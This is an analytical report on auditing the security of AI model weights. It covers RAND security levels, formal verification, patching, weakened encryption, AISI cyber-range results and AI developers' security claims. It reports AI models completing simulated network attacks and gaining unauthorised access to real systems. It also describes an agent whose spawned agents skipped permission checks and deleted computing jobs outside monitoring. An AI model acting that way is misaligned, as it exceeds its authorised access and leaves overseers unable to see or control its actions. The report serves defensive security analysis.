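Even if a developer meets all three conditions, the protection still depends on a secure chip, correct code and strong encryption. The replies also have to leave the environment, so if a flaw in the approved code lets an intruder alter them, the intruder can hide data in them just as on an ordinary server. The developer therefore still needs an output limit.

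At SL5, RAND offers a stricter option, a tamperproof module that holds the weights themselves and has no function that outputs them. People could query the model and train it further within limits that the module's hardware would enforce. RAND said developers would have to build this module because they could not buy one.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work that would improve AI security. The respondents ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and formal verification ninth.

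### Formal proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For example, a proof can show that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, a kind of error that attackers often exploit. The proof covers every input within its scope, including those that nobody thought to test.

A second program, the proof checker, confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker is small, that people have verified the checker itself, and that it rejects any invalid proof. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor or an AI model that sometimes makes things up.

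Most software has long gone without formal verification because writing the proofs takes so much expert labor. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann predicts that AI models will make proofs take far less work to write, so that developers can verify much more of their software.

The wording of each result determines what an auditor can conclude from it. Suppose a proof shows that a program which does one thing at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a class of attack within those limits, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. If someone had to fix a bug before the proof would work, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so the auditor also has to check that the developer is running that version.

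A correct proof can also fail to rule out theft. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight when a user asks for it by number. Even if someone proved that the code never returns more than one weight at a time, a thief could run it repeatedly until he had them all. Similarly, the backup program in the fictional attack chain could be free of memory errors and still send the weights to the attacker's server, because its settings listed that server as the destination.

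The developer has to choose the right property to prove, and for model weights a good candidate is the output limit. SL4 already requires connections to the weights to pass through very simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code, and RAND asks for formal verification of key hardware at SL5. A developer with a 1 TB model could try to prove that, whatever anyone sends it, this hardware never lets out more than 137 MB a day, the SL4 limit for a model of that size. If the proof succeeded, the auditor would only have to check for connections that bypass the hardware.

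## How changes in attackers' abilities affect the levels

Most controls on RAND's lists are less effective against more capable attackers. A hardware limit on outgoing data is an exception, because it slows an expert as much as an amateur. RAND defines SL3 by the attackers it should stop, ten professionals with a million dollars, so an SL3 system has to become stronger as those attackers become more capable. But the SL3 list still contains the measures that RAND chose in 2024. A developer could therefore pass the same audit every year while its chance of stopping a theft fell.

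RAND's scores for attack vectors reflect what was feasible in 2024. RAND expected new vectors to appear and new tools to make existing attacks easier. It also expected its advice on AI-specific measures to change rapidly.

Under RAND's rule for placing measures, the lists should change as attackers' abilities change. OC3 attackers scored 1 for side-channel attacks, meaning their chance of success is at most 20 per cent, so protection against these attacks begins at SL4. If better tools raised that chance from 15 to 25 per cent, the score would become 2, and the rule would move the protection to SL3. Until someone revised the SL3 list, an SL3 auditor would have no reason to check for it.

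One item in the lists does adjust as attackers' abilities change. From SL2 upwards, the security team has to keep up with new threats and adapt to them. A strict auditor could use this item to fail a developer that had ignored a new kind of attack. But confirming that the team reads the news and holds a monthly meeting is much easier than judging whether it has adapted enough.

### AI models in test networks

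The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

A theft usually takes many skills in sequence, so AISI also built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt.

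A newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so models from more than one company had this ability.

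Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better on the first range, since the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But even a 30 per cent success rate is useful to an attacker who can try again, because five independent attempts would give him an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

The models began with access to the network, so these results resemble a red team's "assumed breach" and don't show that a model could get in from outside. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that AISI also stresses that the conditions were controlled. A model that can finish a range might still fail against staff who isolate an infected computer within minutes, as the water utility did in CISA's exercises. However, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia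 Inquirer (2026).

### Seven days to install an update

At SL3, a developer has to install critical security updates within seven days on production systems and within two days on personal devices. A system that misses the deadline loses access. SL2 allows 21 days for production systems.

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old version with the new one, work out what the flaw was, and write a program that exploits it. An AI developer using the software is exposed from the day the attackers succeed until it installs the update.

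Some of the cases RAND cites involved flaws that had gone unpatched for years. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, used flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. The breach of LastPass, the password manager company, began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A seven-day patching deadline would have removed these flaws years before the attacks, provided it covered the machines involved.

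The deadline gives much less protection if attackers need only days or hours. Suppose that five serious flaws a year affect a developer's production systems, at different times, and that the developer installs each update on the last permitted day. The table shows how many days a year attackers could use one of the flaws. The delays are illustrative.

| Time from published fix to working attack | SL2 deadline (21 days) | SL3 deadline (7 days) | Developer that updates within 1 day |
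|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 day | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 104 | 34 | 4 |

An auditor would mark the SL3 developer as compliant in every row, but would learn more by recording how long each update took and comparing that with how quickly attackers were exploiting newly published flaws that year.

AI can shorten both the time attackers need to turn a fix into an attack and the time a developer needs to install the fix. AISI's tasks include reverse engineering (working out how a program works from the finished product) and exploitation, the two skills the attackers need. Defenders can use the same models to test updates and install them sooner, although a faulty update installed in a hurry can take a service down. If the attackers' time fell from ten days to one and the developer's from seven days to one, the developer would be no more exposed than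 before.

An unpatched flaw isn't enough to steal the weights. The attacker also has to reach the affected system, and SL3's second security layer should still hold. But in the days before the flaw is patched, anyone who has the exploit can get through the first layer, including people who could never have found the flaw themselves. Patching deadlines don't help against a flaw that attackers find before defenders do. RAND cites reports that attackers used Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, for months before its disclosure.

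### Encryption that weakens by itself

Encryption can weaken even if the developer does everything on time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing their unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

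They added that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies that deal with cybersecurity, had seen no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These statements are compatible with the findings, because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

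In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new way to attack AES, the most widely used block cipher. The attack works on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, so it did not affect any system in use. The same research significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

RAND's lists rely heavily on encryption. SL2, for example, requires developers to encrypt network traffic by default but doesn't specify an algorithm. An auditor who correctly confirmed this encryption in 2025 would be right to confirm it again today. But if the traffic used one of the weakened algorithms, the developer was less secure than either of them believed, even though nothing on its own systems had changed.

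Replacing the encryption algorithm also can't protect data that an attacker has already copied. An attacker who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights in 2025 could keep the recording and decrypt it once an attack on the algorithm became practical. A state that already knew of the algorithm's weakness could decrypt it immediately.

The remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now but will now finish in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several older encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

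Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that agility is now the measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single algorithm. An auditor can assess agility by asking where a developer uses each algorithm and how long replacing it would take. A developer that could switch in a month is better prepared than one that would need three years, even if both use the same algorithm today and have completed the same RAND list.

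### Can a lone hacker now do a syndicate's work?

An OC2 attacker is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The outsiders in OC3 are a group of ten professionals with several months and $1 million. If AI tools let an OC2 attacker do what that group can, a developer with only the SL2 measures would be vulnerable to far more people.

RAND defines each class by comparison with a typical team, so there are two ways to describe a change in attackers' abilities. A lone hacker who can use AI to match ten unaided professionals of 2024 might now count as OC3. Or he might still count as OC2, in which case OC2 has become stronger and the SL2 list is out of date. The risk to the developer is the same either way, but an auditor who writes "resists OC2" should state whether that includes hackers who use AI.

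AISI's results support part of the case. A model that completes the 32-step attack can supply skills that the lone professional lacks, but the test doesn't show that it could do as much work as a syndicate's team. The attack takes a human about 20 hours. If the professional works for three weeks and the ten-person team for twelve, at 40 hours a week each, he has 120 hours and the team has 4,800. The attack would then take a sixth of his time and less than half a per cent of theirs. To buy the missing 4,680 hours with his $10,000, he would have to pay no more than about $2 for each hour of expert work that the AI replaced.

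More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible and that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories know the technology well, but the letter is a forecast, and some of the companies sell security products.

OC2 and OC3 also differ in more than skill and labour. RAND's experts gave OC2 a score of 1 for bribery and OC3 a score of 4. An AI model can write a convincing message to an unhappy engineer, but it can't give an attacker with $10,000 the money for a large bribe or the legitimate login that an insider already has.

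Attackers may not get access to the strongest models. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it planned at first to give only trusted testers access to the most powerful of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a restriction helps until someone offers a comparable model without it, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

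AI also helps defenders. The open letter credits it with giving them new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Leading AI developers should benefit more than most, because they can search their own code for flaws using models that outsiders don't have yet. But they still have to fix the flaws they find, and an attacker may need only one that they missed.

Lone hackers have probably moved closer to syndicates in their ability to find and exploit software flaws, but much less in anything that takes money, people or inside access. A developer at SL2 therefore has good reason to bring forward the SL3 measures against software attacks, such as faster updates and a second security layer. The change gives it less reason to do the same with the measures against bribery.

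### Rewriting the list for SL5

RAND's 2026 report on research secrets lists 44 attack vectors and defines five new levels, but RAND designed these for ideas and methods, not to update the lists for weights. The most detailed revision for weights is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. A non-profit task force wrote it with help from AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

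The draft covers more than theft. It aims to protect models against tampering and disruption too, and it extends to research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of models. It also makes several of RAND's ideas more specific:

- **Weight enclaves:** Systems with direct access to the weights sit in special zones inside an isolated network. Each zone occupies a single building and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.
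- **Approved code only:** Nothing runs in an enclave until staff have tested and signed it, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. AI models that carry out research run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.
- **Screening of incoming data:** Training data and other outside material wait in a separate area until the developer has checked them for content meant to sabotage a model.
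- **Chips that protect themselves:** AI chips should keep their memory secret even from the computer that hosts them. The task force notes that current commercial products still fall short, partly because their makers don't try to defend against physical attacks.
- **Graded staff vetting:** Employees fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only those at the highest may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present.

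The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. Two suppliers are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, but if both devices used the same algorithm, a mathematical weakness like the one announced in December could defeat both. An auditor would therefore have to compare the algorithms as well as the suppliers.

The task force built the standard on NIST's catalogue of security controls, quoting NIST's wording and adding its own requirements. Assessors could therefore adapt NIST's procedures, but the draft lacks its own section on assessing conformity. For buildings, it follows the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, except that the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a building qualifies. That person may know the building best, but also works for the company that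 wants to use it.

Better methods of assessment are still needed. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells auditing and red-teaming, as the paper discloses.

The task force's first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves much else for later versions. The task force warns that SL5 needs many other controls, so a developer that met every requirement in the draft would not have reached SL5. Later versions will probably add measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to steal their own weights. The task force also doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone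 can reliably detect sabotaged data, or whether long-distance links can be made safe from states.

Starting with the measures that take longest to implement is sensible, but the developer has to choose them years before it knows what attackers will be able to do. A building designed in 2026 may face its first serious attack in 2029. This uncertainty favours controls whose effect depends little on the attacker's skill, such as the physical limit on data leaving an enclave.

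### How long a confirmation stays informative

An auditor's statement that a control exists can remain true for years, but it becomes less informative about whether the control resists attackers much sooner, as their abilities improve. The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have put that timescale at months. In a joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, they wrote that "It is not enough to have controls" and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident.

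AI models' success rate on AISI's expert tasks also rose from zero to nearly three-quarters in little more than a year. According to Help Net Security, METR, a non-profit research group, found that AI's ability in software engineering had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI found its own estimates consistent with METR's. At that pace, this ability would grow about sevenfold between annual audits and about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones.

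A year is too long to rely on an auditor's conclusion about how well a control resists software attacks, and a few months is a more reasonable limit. A confirmed bandwidth limit should stay effective for longer, until somebody adds another connection or finds a better way to compress weights. Nobody can predict whether confirmed encryption will stay secure for decades or fail the week after the audit.

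An auditor can account for changes in attackers' abilities by writing down what the audit's conclusion assumes about those abilities. For an SL3 developer, the assumptions might be that attackers need at least seven days to exploit a newly published flaw, that nobody has a practical attack on the algorithms in use, and that the red team had AI tools as good as a syndicate's. If one assumption stopped being true in March, the developer could recheck the controls that depended on it without waiting for the December audit.

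## What AI developers claim and what outside reviews have found

AI developers make three kinds of statement about their security: that they have certain controls, that their controls match one of RAND's levels, and that a particular kind of attacker would fail to steal their weights. Only the third is a claim about resistance, and it takes the most evidence to support. Developers sometimes make all three on the same page. Many of their sentences also describe an aim or a recommendation, so readers have to check whether a company is describing its current security.

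Most of these statements come from developers' policies for handling dangerous abilities in their models. Anthropic has the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it supplements with Risk Reports every few months. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, has a Risk Management Framework.

| Developer and date | Operative words | What they describe |
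|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | Ten "notable security controls" | Controls the company has |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Security controls for models with "High" capability | Controls the company requires of itself |
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | "attempted to broadly align our program" with three general standards | An effort to match standards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Controls "generally aligned with" RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 | Protection it recommends for models with certain abilities |
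| Anthropic, policy, February 2026 | "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Protection it recommends to the whole industry for some models |
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | An aim, with exclusions |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | A result |

RAND allows developers to depart from its lists, so Google DeepMind's phrase "generally aligned" could honestly describe a company that has replaced a few measures with good substitutes, but it could also describe one with no protection against bribery. An auditor can't test the claim until the developer explains which measures it left out and what it does instead.

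xAI names an attacker and promises a result, which is the strongest kind of claim in the table. But a "motivated non-state actor" could be a student with a grudge or a syndicate of ten professionals, so the words cover everything from OC1 to OC3. If xAI means the syndicate, the claim goes beyond SL3, which requires only that such an operation would probably fail.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for outside auditors to check that the company's security complies with relevant standards and is robust against the threats it has identified. Such an audit would come closer to measuring resistance to attackers than a SOC 2 examination does, but the result would still depend on which threats OpenAI had identified.

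Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". SL4 appears only among the recommendations, for models that could significantly help attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to create new chemical or biological weapons, or that could greatly speed up AI research. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic's own plan includes "moonshot" security research and central logs of all critical AI development work. Anthropic also says a company could need less protection if a credible agreement bound other developers and states, because they would no longer count as threats to each other's weights.

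Companies can also cite their hiring as evidence of security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic are responding to foreign spies, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. People who have run espionage operations should know better than most which defences hinder spies. But hiring them, like funding a red team, shows effort rather than results, and outsiders would learn more from what the new staff had caught.

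### The attackers that Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Despite the similar name, it isn't RAND's SL3. It covers filters against misuse as well as the security of weights, and Anthropic lists three kinds of attacker that it does not aim to stop:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new attack chains or by compromising insiders;
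- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains from zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's standard differs most clearly from SL3 in that it excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A senior researcher with a legitimate login, who belongs to RAND's OC3, would probably count as one, so Anthropic could fully meet its own standard and still fall short of the half of SL3 that concerns insiders.

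According to Anthropic (2026), the standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them, and called the revision minor. The same month, it announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect. Controls that did nothing about a disgruntled engineer with access to the weights could therefore have failed the standard on 13 May and passed it on 14 May.

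It is also somewhat unclear how many people the definition covers. Anthropic's models run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own service. If "access" means authority to handle weights, the excluded group may be fairly small. If "access" includes the ability to administer or physically reach a machine that processes them, the group also includes some of the cloud companies' technicians. An auditor could ask Anthropic how many people each reading excludes.

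Anthropic writes that its programme protects weights against "most non-state attackers", including cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes about ten exceptional groups, but a syndicate with a million dollars should still be covered because it has nothing like a state's resources. RAND's experts thought such a syndicate had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of using a zero-day to get closer to the weights at an average company, so Anthropic would have to show that its controls can withstand such an attack.

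Anthropic acknowledges these limits. When it announced the standard in 2025, it wrote that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's second Risk Report on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the same exclusions of states and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic added in the report that no leading AI developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

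It also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Also, as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its service or to train a rival model on its outputs, a thief who wants the same abilities has more reason to steal the weights.

A company's admission of weakness is more believable than a boast, since the company gains little by inventing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found Anthropic's August report somewhat reassuring because it disclosed alarming things that the company didn't have to disclose. His reassurance depended on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst of them, which an outside reader cannot check.

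### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

The ten controls that Anthropic lists come from several of RAND's levels. They include hardware security keys, which RAND asks for at SL2; a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which RAND introduces at SL3; and a restriction that lets employees' devices run only approved software, which RAND doesn't require until SL4. A company can therefore be ahead of SL3 on one control and behind it on another, so its level can't be worked out by counting its controls.

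The rest of the list includes a second person's approval for access to the weights, a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own computer. This addresses a weakness that attack chains rely on, because the thief would also need a foothold inside an approved network.

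Several important SL3 measures are missing from the ten listed controls, including honeypots and an elite outside red team. Anthropic described both in a non-binding October 2024 plan that it still publishes. The company intended to set up decoys that included fake weights, give researchers tools that don't require direct access to the weights, and hire outside teams to imitate insiders and compromised suppliers. It may have done all of this, since the list covers only "notable" controls. But the list doesn't show which plans Anthropic completed, and it includes no results from any simulated theft.

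By August 2026, Anthropic had added caveats to its list of ten security controls. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic redacted the caveats on six controls and did not identify which six, so readers cannot tell whether a given control has a hidden caveat. Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, because revealing that a barrier doesn't cover certain machines would help attackers. But it means outsiders have to trust somebody who has read the full version.

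Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy defined ASL-3 by goals and by specific lists of required controls, but the company has since dropped the lists because it found them "overly rigid". The change fits RAND's warning against treating lists as a substitute for a security team's judgement. It also removes the easiest way for an outsider to find fault, which was to identify a required control that was missing. A critic of a policy that requires only that weights be "highly protected" has to show that the whole system is too weak.

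The August report describes an incident that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents missed. An employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. An auditor who asked only whether Anthropic monitored its AI agents could have missed this gap. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

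### The EU's code of practice

European rules connect a statement about attackers to a list of controls. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, and it sets out the following steps for protecting them:

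1. The developer defines a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its measures should stop. These have to include outside attackers not backed by a state, insiders, and any others the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.
2. It puts in place measures that meet the goal, including those in an appendix. The appendix covers matters such as keeping a register of the devices and places that hold weights, encrypting stored weights, and checking the background of staff.
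3. If a listed measure doesn't suit the developer's organisation or equipment, it can use another that achieves the same objective.

Under this arrangement, a developer that had every measure in the appendix but could not stop the attackers in its Security Goal would not satisfy the code. The right to substitute measures avoids the rigidity that Anthropic complained of, and auditors can still use the list to look for gaps. The appendix includes security reviews and red-teaming, so developers should also produce some evidence about attacks.

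The code's weak point is that developers write their own goals. It does not specify how likely security measures must be to "stop" an attacker, and it requires a goal to cover insiders without specifying how much access those insiders have. Anthropic could argue that a goal limited to unsophisticated insiders is enough, and a regulator could reply that insiders with access to the weights matter most. METR (2025), the evaluation group, has published an example framework that draws mainly on this chapter. It is written for a hypothetical developer, with placeholders for a real one to fill in. Two companies could complete such a document equally carefully and still plan for very different attackers.

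The code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would have no reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But it also means that a model can become exempt as downloadable models improve, even if its developer still considers it dangerous.

### The security reviews of December 2026

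On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the story.

The headlines were about Chinese hackers, but a reviewer who rated a company SL3 would conclude that it was vulnerable to states without simulating a state attack, because resistance to states begins at SL4. More surprisingly, the rating implies that the companies may not fully withstand attacks by criminals and their own staff.

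Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, put it more strongly than the anonymous sources, telling the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The word "fully" suggests she meant that they lack some of the controls listed for SL3, but she could also have meant that they can't resist the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Readers also can't tell how large the gap is. A company "just below" SL3 might lack one minor measure, or it might be unable to stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights. RAND's experts often disagreed about which measures mattered most.

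Other accounts of the story differ slightly. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts the companies "at or below" SL3, which allows a much lower rating than "just below". An introductory summary on the same page calls SL3 "required", though RAND doesn't require it of anyone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. This matters because a company may guard its newest model much more closely than one it released two years ago.

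The accounts leave the most important facts about the reviews unsettled:

- **Who carried them out.** The accounts describe RAND as the author of the scale. Anthropic said that RAND also did the assessments.
- **When.** ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account, calls the assessments new but gives no date. A review from the spring would describe a different system from one in November.
- **How.** Nobody has said publicly whether the reviewers checked controls, attacked the systems, or did both.

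Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had worked without access to its internal systems. If RAND had no such access, its reviewers could have studied published documents, interviewed people who know the company, and looked at what is visible from the internet. They could not have inspected settings, counted the people able to copy the weights, or run the red-team test that RAND asks for at SL3.

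A limited outside review can support a low rating better than a high one. Outside reviewers can learn that a measure is missing if the company admits it or a former employee reports it, but they have much more trouble confirming that a control exists everywhere and has worked all year. If the reviews were as limited as Anthropic says, a rating below SL3 would be more credible than a rating of SL3.

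Anthropic's own statements make the lower rating plausible, since the company doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, who are among the attackers SL3 covers. But this agreement may add little evidence. If the reviewers had no inside access, they may have relied on the same Risk Reports, and their rating would then not be independent of the company's statements.

Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and these accounts include no reply from OpenAI on the substance. Neither company has published the reviews. Even a one-page summary of their scope, dates and methods would help outsiders without pointing attackers to weaknesses.

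Rosen also explained why companies might stay at this level. According to Mehta, she said that stronger security would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. She wanted the government to share its expertise and classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies "could do a lot more" and should be made to. Both were talking about resisting states, so their remarks don't show whether the companies could stop a syndicate.

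### Earlier estimates

Outsiders had warned about the same companies before, mostly without using RAND's scale. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, had found weak security at AI developers. Co-founder Edouard Harris said security was "far lower" at smaller developers than at large companies such as Google and Microsoft. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, a statement an auditor cannot check. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

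Harris and his brother went further in a report in April 2025. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they warned that attackers could steal or spy on models in the leading AI data centres, and could disable the buildings for months at fairly low cost. The same was likely true of the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. Harris feared that developers might end up with dozens of sites that nobody could later make secure enough.

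Comparing these estimates with the December ratings doesn't show whether security has improved, because they measure different things. The 2025 report was about protecting buildings from state attackers, while SL3 is about protecting companies from criminals and insiders. A developer could strengthen its logins and approval rules enough to rise from SL2 to SL3 while its building remained just as easy for a state to attack. Neither outsiders nor Anthropic itself thinks any leading developer can reliably keep a determined state away from its weights.

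### Access to a model and possession of its weights

In April 2026 outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed AISI's 32-step attack on a test network. ai.rud.is summarises the company's account. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send queries to a model. The key worked for several models and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had accessed weights or customers' data.

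The contractors could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights. Every query ran on machines under Anthropic's control, so their access ended when the company cancelled the key. If they had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

The incident is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal. An API key normally gives no way to read the weights, so it's plausible that the contractors never had access to them. The contractors could still have done harm, because a person with access to a model that is good at hacking can use it to hack, and someone who collects enough of its answers can train another model to imitate some of its abilities. Anthropic counts such copying as a successful attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts, provided that the copy also gains real ability.

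The incident is also weak evidence that the weights were safe, because nobody involved is known to have tried to take them.

The contractors got in through a supplier, as the thieves at Target did, and a review of Anthropic's own network might have missed the flawed platform. Supplier access and the scope of a review also affect the security of model weights.

The ninety-minute response was fast, but it began only after the model had been exposed for about two weeks. Without a limit on outgoing data, a thief of weights could have taken all of them in that time. Under RAND's example limit for SL4, equivalent to 137 MB a day for a 1 TB model, the thief could have taken about 1.9 GB, less than 2 per cent of the 100 GB needed. Anthropic has such limits but does not publish the figures.

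A second problem with outside vendors lasted much longer, from May 2025 until April 2026. The filters meant to block dangerous biological questions did not work on traffic from people whom vendors employed to give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing drew attention to the gap. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no concerning misuse.

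These filters guard against misuse rather than theft, but the failure is relevant to every control a developer claims to have. Anthropic had the filters and described them publicly, but for eleven months it was wrong about where they applied. It had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. A developer could make the same honest mistake about which machines its bandwidth limit covers, and an auditor who checked only the main service would miss it.

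Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents that year, in which the company's own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because a testing company had set up its environment wrongly. Headlines about these incidents and the April breach can easily sound like news of stolen weights, but whether weights were stolen depends on what left the company's control.

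### What the embedded evaluators examine

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic, and METR will publish its results. The public knows who these reviewers are and that they have had access inside the company, which addresses two of the problems with the December reviews.

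It is less clear whether any of them will examine how easily someone could steal the weights. Anthropic introduced the programme as a way to assess its "models and safety practices", and it asks for expertise in measuring what models can do and how such tests go wrong. Someone can have that expertise without knowing how to get past a data centre's guards. Accenture sells security services, so it may be better placed to examine networks, but that doesn't establish what Anthropic has asked it to do.

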